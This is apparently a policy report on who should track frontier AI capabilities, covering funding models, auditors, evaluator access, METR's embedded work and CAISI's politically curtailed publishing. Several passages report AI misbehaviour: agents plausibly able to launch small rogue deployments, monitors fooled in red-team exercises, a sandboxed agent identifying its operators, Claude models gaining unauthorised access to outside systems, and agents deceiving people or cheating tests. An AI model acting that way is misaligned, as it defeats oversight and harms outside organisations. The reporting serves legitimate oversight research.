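Ministers can silence a government institute, nonprofits can't require developers to give them access, panels publish slowly, and developers choose which of their own results to show. Some critics conclude that a new body should maintain the public record, and others would divide the work among several organisations.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who could demand access | Who would publish | If participants disagree |
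|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed research institute | AI companies and foundations, mostly through a one-off gift | Nobody, since it wouldn't test models | Its scholars | Scholars can publish their own views |
| Benchmarking consortium | Insurers, a trust set up by AI companies, or a public body | Nobody | The consortium | No rule proposed |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developers they check | The verifiers, by law | Mainly the developers | Verifiers can report a developer to prosecutors |
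| Several separate trackers | Each tracker's own funders | Only a tracker with a law behind it | Each tracker | Readers see both results |

### An endowed institute

Wallsten (2026) makes the fullest case for a new body in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, but the paper gives only its author's views.

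Wallsten rejects government as a home because new agencies are politically fragile. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, lost its original mission within about eighteen months. Universities have their own priorities. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although Wallsten considers it arguably the world's most influential research group on AI governance and says it hadn't run out of money. The philosophy faculty that housed it had frozen the institute's fundraising and then declined to renew contracts. Groups that depend on industry tend to publish only what all their members can accept. Wallsten calls the Partnership on AI, founded by Amazon, Google and other technology firms, "a very well-funded conversation".

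Some of this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Wallsten counts UK AISI as a second example of fragility because the British government renamed it and narrowed its scope, but Transformer reports that by July 2026 it had almost six times CAISI's funding. Stanford's AI Index has also lasted nine editions inside a university. But CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments three months after Wallsten's paper came out, which supports the point about fragility.

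Wallsten proposes a $250 million endowment, mostly from AI companies, that would pay for about $12 million of work a year indefinitely. Donors would get no board seats or veto and could not take their money back. Meta has done something similar with the $280 million trust that funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Wallsten admits that an endowment can't remove all influence, because the founders' choices about the board and its mandate shape an institution long after they step back.

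But the institute wouldn't keep a record of what models can do. Its fourteen resident scholars would study companies, governments and their incentives. They might assess each year whether developers' safety frameworks change how the developers behave, or investigate why a safeguard failed. None of this requires access to a company's models. Wallsten even criticises national institutes, saying they test models because testing is something they can measure. The budget fits that view: it allots $300,000 a year to computing and data and $1.6 million to editing and events.

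An endowment could still fund a tracker, but it would have to be much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. At Wallsten's rate of spending, that would take an endowment of $1.75 billion. The tracker would then be financially independent, but it would still need developers' goodwill to test models before release. Wallsten designed the institute to do without such access partly because relying on goodwill pushes organisations towards consensus.

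### Who would pay for AI's crash tests

American car insurers solved a similar problem decades ago through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes cars and publishes ratings that buyers can understand. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, the legal scholar Frazier (2023) proposes an AI body modelled on the IIHS.

The idea began with academics who published research on how people got hurt in car crashes. They had no power over carmakers, but their results were specific enough that carmakers quickly added safer door latches. In 1959 three insurance associations founded the IIHS to do such work on a larger scale, and insurers have funded it ever since.

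The insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have good reason to want accurate ratings. When a car protects its passengers badly, insurers pay for the injuries, so a flattering rating costs them money. They also have no stake in whether one carmaker outsells another. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, the IIHS found that the new cars cost more to repair after the same tests. The IIHS has also had to keep changing its frontal crash tests, partly because carmakers learned to do well on the old ones. AI evaluators have the same problem with benchmarks, which become outdated much faster.

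Frazier wants the AI consortium to develop tests continually and publish the results for the public and regulators. It would need someone to fill the insurers' role as funder, and Frazier offers three possibilities. Insurers could fund it if a market for AI insurance develops. The largest AI companies could set up a trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board. Or the consortium could get public money outside the yearly budget process, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does through the Federal Reserve.

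A trust funded by the AI companies would be much weaker than the original, because it would be like carmakers paying for the crash tests. Insurers would be better funders. Companies that sell cyber insurance may be the closest match, since they pay when hackers get into a customer's network and would benefit from knowing how well models can hack.

But insurers don't have an interest in the whole record. An insurer that excludes catastrophes from its policies has little reason to pay for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Car safety ratings also measure something that benefits drivers, insurers and pedestrians alike, whereas a more capable model may be better for its buyer and worse for everyone else. Insurers would probably pay for a rating of how often models cause losses, which would be useful but wouldn't show what the models can do.

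Frazier acknowledges another difference. Car crashes are sudden and visible, and the public understands what causes them. Harm from AI may take years to appear and be hard to trace, so it would be difficult to check the consortium's ratings against real losses.

Frazier also leaves open whether the consortium would be public, private or mixed, and whether it would involve AI companies directly in its daily work. Their involvement would help with access, but Frazier proposes no rule for what happens when a company objects to a test. An unwelcome result could then stall in a committee that includes the company it concerns.

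### The consortium that CAISI would co-lead

In 2026, IFP proposed a partnership between government and industry with a narrower purpose. CAISI and AI companies would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium to develop ways to check how companies and countries use their AI chips. One method is to record a data centre's power use and infer what kind of work it is doing. Another is to rerun a small sample of the work and see whether the results match. If such tools worked, rivals could agree to limit dangerous kinds of AI research without having to trust each other.

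Philanthropists and federal agencies would fund the consortium, and industry would contribute hardware. The consortium would award grants, run prize competitions and build test equipment. It would have no power to demand anyone's models, and it wouldn't publish capability scores. IFP thinks the consortium could operate without the government, but that the leading companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes part.

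Companies and governments can cooperate on tools because they all need them to work. A capability tracker is harder to share because a low score embarrasses a member and a high score on a hacking test may bring it under regulation. To measure capabilities, IFP instead proposes a stronger CAISI that would place staff inside AI companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. It also wants companies to publish general measures of their models' abilities, but recommends against requiring this by law.

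### Licensed auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private verifiers to check whether the largest developers follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Developers would have to give verifiers sufficient access to company materials. CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

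The case for using private organisations is that they can move faster than a federal regulator. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also says that state attorneys general could receive the audits and help enforce the law so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Fees from verifiers and large developers would help pay for CAISI's supervision, on top of the $100 million a year that the draft would authorise. Nobody could sue a verifier for losses from a model it had audited, which would encourage firms to enter the business but remove one reason to be careful.

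The draft's main weakness as a basis for a public record is that verifiers would send their audits to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked, while the public would see only the developers' own frameworks and model reports. A verifier could refer a violation to prosecutors, but a disagreement about how capable a model is might never become public.

The Illinois audit law requires some publication. California and New York only ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says an Illinois auditor must be able to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any deviations.

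The law tries to keep the auditor independent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor. By Kalkar and colleagues' standard, the developer may pay the auditor but should not choose it.

The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Because the audit concerns compliance, a developer could pass it every year without the public learning anything new about what its models can do.

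Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire auditors much sooner than 2028 under a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no set date for the auditors to finish. None of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The companies' minimum internal standards are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before there are any agreed standards to audit against.

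Auditors themselves have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors will undercut those who do the job properly. Both articles come from people who sell audits and might gain from rules that keep new competitors out. Still, the danger they describe is real when companies can choose their own auditors, and licensing is a sensible response. It would make auditors more trustworthy, but wouldn't by itself turn their findings into a public record.

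### Several trackers with shared tasks

The remaining option, and the closest to what already exists, is for UK AISI, Epoch AI, METR and others to keep separate trackers but share more of their tasks and data. Each would choose its own scaffold, computing budget and scoring rules, and publish its results when ready, with no other member able to veto them.

Each tracker would keep its existing funders, so a single donor or minister could damage only part of the record. The shared tasks would need separate funding, which no funder has an obvious duty to provide. Access would remain uneven, because a tracker with legal powers could demand to see a model while the rest would have to buy access or ask for it. Developers might then favour the trackers that assessed them leniently. The trackers could make this harder by agreeing to report whenever a developer gave some of them access and refused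 others.

The obvious objection to dividing authority among several trackers is that none of them would have the final say. If they disagree, politicians and companies can quote whichever one suits them. IFP points out that Anthropic's measurements suggested its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend in AI progress, but as of August 2026 Epoch's showed no recent speed-up. A senator could cite Anthropic to argue for regulating AI, or Epoch to argue against it.

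But a single tracker wouldn't have settled the question. Readers would have had one answer and no sign that it was in doubt. Disagreement between trackers shows readers which findings to treat as tentative and gives researchers something specific to investigate.

This only works if the trackers make different mistakes. Suppose that the typical error in each tracker's score is σ, and that a share ρ of the error variance (the average squared error) comes from something they have in common, such as the same badly designed tasks. If n trackers average their scores, the typical error of the average is

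σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four trackers with independent errors would cut the error in half. If half of the error variance is shared, four trackers would reduce the error by only about a fifth, and even a thousand could not reduce it by more than 30 per cent. Comparing the trackers wouldn't reveal the shared error, because that error would push all their scores in the same direction.

The trackers should therefore share some tasks and keep others private. If two of them get clearly different scores on the same tasks, they must have run or scored the tests differently. If a model does well on the shared tasks but badly on the private ones, the shared tasks may be faulty or may have leaked into its training data. Leaks become more likely as more organisations hold copies of the shared tasks.

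Having several trackers also protects the record from being shut down. If CAISI had kept the only record, an administrative order would have ended it in June 2026. When a law needs a single number, such as to decide which models require an audit, legislators can name one tracker and leave the others free to contradict it.

A shortage of people is a more serious problem for this plan than a lack of authority. Wallsten responds to the argument for several research institutes by saying that the field has too little talent to spread among them. In Wallsten's account, nuclear strategy developed mainly at the RAND Corporation and spread from there. Separate bodies also need a common vocabulary before they can coordinate.

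The reply is more persuasive for the theoretical work that Wallsten has in mind than for testing. Evaluators already share software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, and have methods that others can copy, but skilled testers are scarce. It would be wasteful for every tracker to write its own tasks and pay its own experts to time them, so the tasks and timings are the best things to share. Trackers gain most from working separately when they run the models and decide what counts as a success. Different definitions of success pushed METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol so far apart.

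## Does a tracker need access to unreleased models?

Shared tasks are only useful for models that trackers can access. Epoch AI's index relies mostly on paid access, so it covers publicly available models and leaves out those that developers use only internally.

Some evaluators think that tracking only released models leaves out the ones that matter most. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release is not an adequate way to manage its risks. By then the developer's researchers may have used the model for months, and thieves could have stolen it. Some models never reach customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, but no customer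 could test it.

Product tests also can't show what a company does in-house. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on conversations with contractors, according to a headline in The Next Web. The public knows this only because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report.

Others argue that access limits an evaluator's freedom, and that most of the public's questions are about models they can use. A hospital choosing software doesn't need to know about Model 2. The delay is also fairly short at present. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, at least 40 days before Anthropic released it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a 40-day lead makes the internal model's time horizon about 1.3 times as long. That difference is small compared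 with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 5 to 40 hours.

But developers decide how long the delay is. If they held back their best models for a year, the same arithmetic would give a factor of ten, and a record of released models would no longer describe the frontier. For some purposes even today's delay is too long. Officials who protect power stations from hackers want to know what a model can do before criminals can buy it. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development has to look inside the companies that develop it.

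### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a desk in the developer's office.

| Access | What it adds | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model as customers get it | Anyone |
| Early interface | Results by release day | CAISI, UK AISI, METR |
| Safeguards removed or changed | Abilities that the public version hides by refusing | UK AISI, for some models; some of the developers' own contractors |
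| Sight of the model's reasoning | Signs that it is cheating or has recognised a test | METR, for some models |
| Internal documents and staff | How the company uses and monitors its models | METR |

Early access through an interface mostly saves time. The tester runs the same tests that a customer could run a few weeks later, and the developer may still change the model before release. This is a small gain for a capability index, since its host can score most models within days of release.

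Removing safeguards makes a bigger difference than getting access before release. If a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, it scores zero on that question whether or not it knows the answer. A tracker that tests only public versions can therefore badly underestimate a model's abilities in biology or hacking, and the error grows as developers get better at making models refuse. A tracker of mathematics or office work doesn't have this problem.

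Many reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full notes help a tester see how a model reached its answer and catch the kind of cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol hard for METR to score.

A tracker can review a developer's internal documents without running the model. For one review in October 2026, METR read Anthropic's private risk report and did no testing of its own.

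### Who gets in

In 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. The announcement did not include Meta. In May the department removed a section describing the three new agreements from its website. All five agreements are voluntary, and Transformer points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI.

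UK AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced plans to test dangerous abilities and safeguards with Microsoft. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models, so its access now includes monitors as well as models.

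METR's access depends heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to 2023. METR produced 12 of them, including every report on an American model, in partnership with the developer, though it could have bought access to those models once they were on sale. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their weights. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and tokens.

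In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. But Gyges points out that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its supervisors away.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, a legal right to test them. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether it complies with the Act, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a risk on a European scale. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3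 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power is of limited use to a tracker. The Act covers models on the European market, and its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service the company offers and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore argue that a model like Model 2 falls outside the law. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so they might not publish what they found. The Commission is still building its own evaluation capacity, and its AI Office gets some of its technical expertise from METR, a nonprofit.

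### METR inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a serious company effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

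Some of the evidence for this was not available to customers. The companies privately reported incidents in which agents had deceived people or gone beyond their instructions. They also told METR enough about the design of their best models for it to conclude that these models can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, where a monitor can read them. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

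METR says this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model on the day of its release.

The findings about ability depended less on special access. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public evidence. METR's November update, which included released models such as GPT-6 Astra, found a similar gap. Access was essential for judging whether a company could lose control of its agents, but its main benefit for a capability record was learning about this gap roughly six months sooner.

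### Who can cut or block a report

An evaluator inside a company learns things it can't publish freely, and the terms have varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model before release | Block conclusions based on confidential information | METR warned readers not to treat it as formal oversight |
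| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Summary on Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | An early version of the model | Review and edit the text before METR approved it | METR published on release day |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence |

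The October review shows why an evaluator would accept such terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

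In the same month, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access on better terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the access covers six METR staff and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

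METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report under the new arrangement, contained less evidence than the October review, even though Anthropic had lost its veto. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Deeper access probably made heavy redaction more likely, because METR had seen far more information that Anthropic would want to withhold.

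METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. This kind of disclosure is much better than silence, because readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

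Access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

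A reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was more confident that it was below 2 than it really was, although none of these statements is false and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

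An outside reader can sometimes get a company to change its own report. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and in May METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded.

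### Evidence and silence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because the science of losing control of AI is too young for them simply to certify companies' claims. Outside scientists may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but Cotra thinks they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. Cotra adds that publishing would help companies learn from each other, since they rarely share details with rivals in private, and would make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to companies.

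Cotra accepts that redactions and a shortage of staff make full openness impossible. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic that fell well short of the standard Cotra had set. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, which took the point from TechCrunch. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a test that depends on secret data.

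Access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say about other subjects. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers. METR also checks new employees' backgrounds and has them practise responding to questions that curious outsiders might ask.

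METR's rules on commenting affect a public record most. Staff may compare two companies' models on METR's tests, but they must base comments about developers only on public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". METR also treats confirming that it lacks access to something as a mistake, because this helps listeners work out what it does have access to. It warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

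These rules are sensible for keeping promises to developers, but they are awkward for the host of a public record. If a journalist asks which company has the most capable AI, a METR employee who knows about a stronger unreleased model has to answer as if that model didn't exist, while Epoch's staff can say what their data show. Readers of a tracker with secret access can't be sure whether a model is missing because it doesn't exist or because the host has promised not to mention it.

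This is a good reason to keep the running record of released models separate from work inside companies. A host that buys its access can publish every score, and its reports contain no confidential material for developers to withhold. Evaluators with deeper access can add findings about internal models when their terms allow it, noting what the developer removed. One organisation can do both jobs, but METR's rules show how much effort that takes.

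### Protecting unreleased models

A tracker that holds an unreleased model, or runs one without safeguards, becomes a target for attackers and could cause accidents. In May 2026 attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, but two months earlier METR's key for public models had been stolen. METR (2026) treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Its controls now include approved devices, restrictions on which programs can run, and yearly outside tests.

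The agents being tested can also cause security problems. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had put in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to reveal nothing about the outside world. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of its research timeline. After agents acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test, AISI changed the security of its frontier evaluations. Its 1 October update also described work still to be done.

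Private contractors have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same evaluation partner. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public.

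Outside scrutiny helped uncover one of these cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A host that tests only released models through a public interface avoids much of this expense, although a released model can still attack a real system if the tester connects it to the internet by mistake. Any host that wants early models with their safeguards off needs security nearly as strong as a developer's. Small nonprofits and university groups would struggle to pay for that, while a government institute can borrow expertise from its country's security agencies.

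### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees being willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

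The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce its confidentiality rules even when an employee shares secrets with an approved evaluator. It could also use those rules to punish an employee for telling an evaluator something embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Either way, other employees have reason to be more careful about what they tell METR, and METR can't know what they leave out.

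The dismissals did not stop METR from publishing about OpenAI. On 22 October it described how one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But the right to publish is of limited use if a company's employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. Access agreements could reduce that fear by naming the staff who may speak and the subjects they may discuss, and by barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits.

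## Can a government institute publish what its government dislikes?

Civil servants who test AI models can face the same problem as the researchers OpenAI dismissed, because their employer may dislike what they find or whom they tell. CAISI is the best-documented case. In three years the US government has renamed it, repeatedly changed its leaders and restricted its reports, and journalists and members of Congress have followed most of this as it happened.

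### From safety to innovation

The Commerce Department created the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. In late 2024 the institute and UK AISI published results from their joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Officials who are supposed to help an industry have some reason to keep quiet about the faults in its products. But Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure, and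 Transformer found that testing continued much as it had under Biden.

The main change was in which results CAISI published. It assessed several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 the following spring, all of them Chinese. NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. The public could read only a handful. By June 2026, when newspapers reported an order to stop publishing, CAISI had gone about a year and a half without a report devoted to an American model.

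### April to July 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He lasted four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

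One can reasonably object to putting someone who has just left a company in charge of judging its models. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the accounts of the removal mention only Anthropic.

The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. The deletion didn't cancel the agreements, but it removed a page where the public could learn how many evaluations CAISI had finished and that developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards. In early December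 the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order Trump signed a week earlier. The article relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI would continue testing in private. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Senator Budd's protest at the end of June also relied on the Journal's article, according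 to the footnotes in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

Rivalry between officials may explain part of this. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. CAISI may have lost a contest over who would run AI testing, without anyone objecting to a particular finding.

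Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had described Fall as CAISI's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

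### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

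Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it soon afterwards. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before the briefing. The White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the text. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

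On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still secret. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the group's allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. In September the group reached an agreement with the government over documents it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. In early November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

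Keeping the rules secret damages a public record almost as much as keeping the results secret. If officials publish nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether the government found nothing alarming, the developer declined to take part, or officials judged that the model wasn't covered.

### What CAISI went on publishing

The Associated Press's report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026) was too broad. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that month, and one of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. CAISI also kept issuing guidance. Its draft on measuring uplift, or how much AI's help improves people's performance, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

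The list shows no report devoted to an American model since the centre became CAISI in June 2025. The last was the joint work with UK AISI in late 2024. Two explanations would resolve the apparent contradiction. Either officials lifted the pause after about five weeks, or it never covered Chinese models. The list would look the same in both cases, because CAISI wasn't publishing reports on American models anyway.

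CAISI (2026) says it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, and NIST released the summary on 17 July. The full text is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. There is no public information on whether other offices had to clear it in those nine days.

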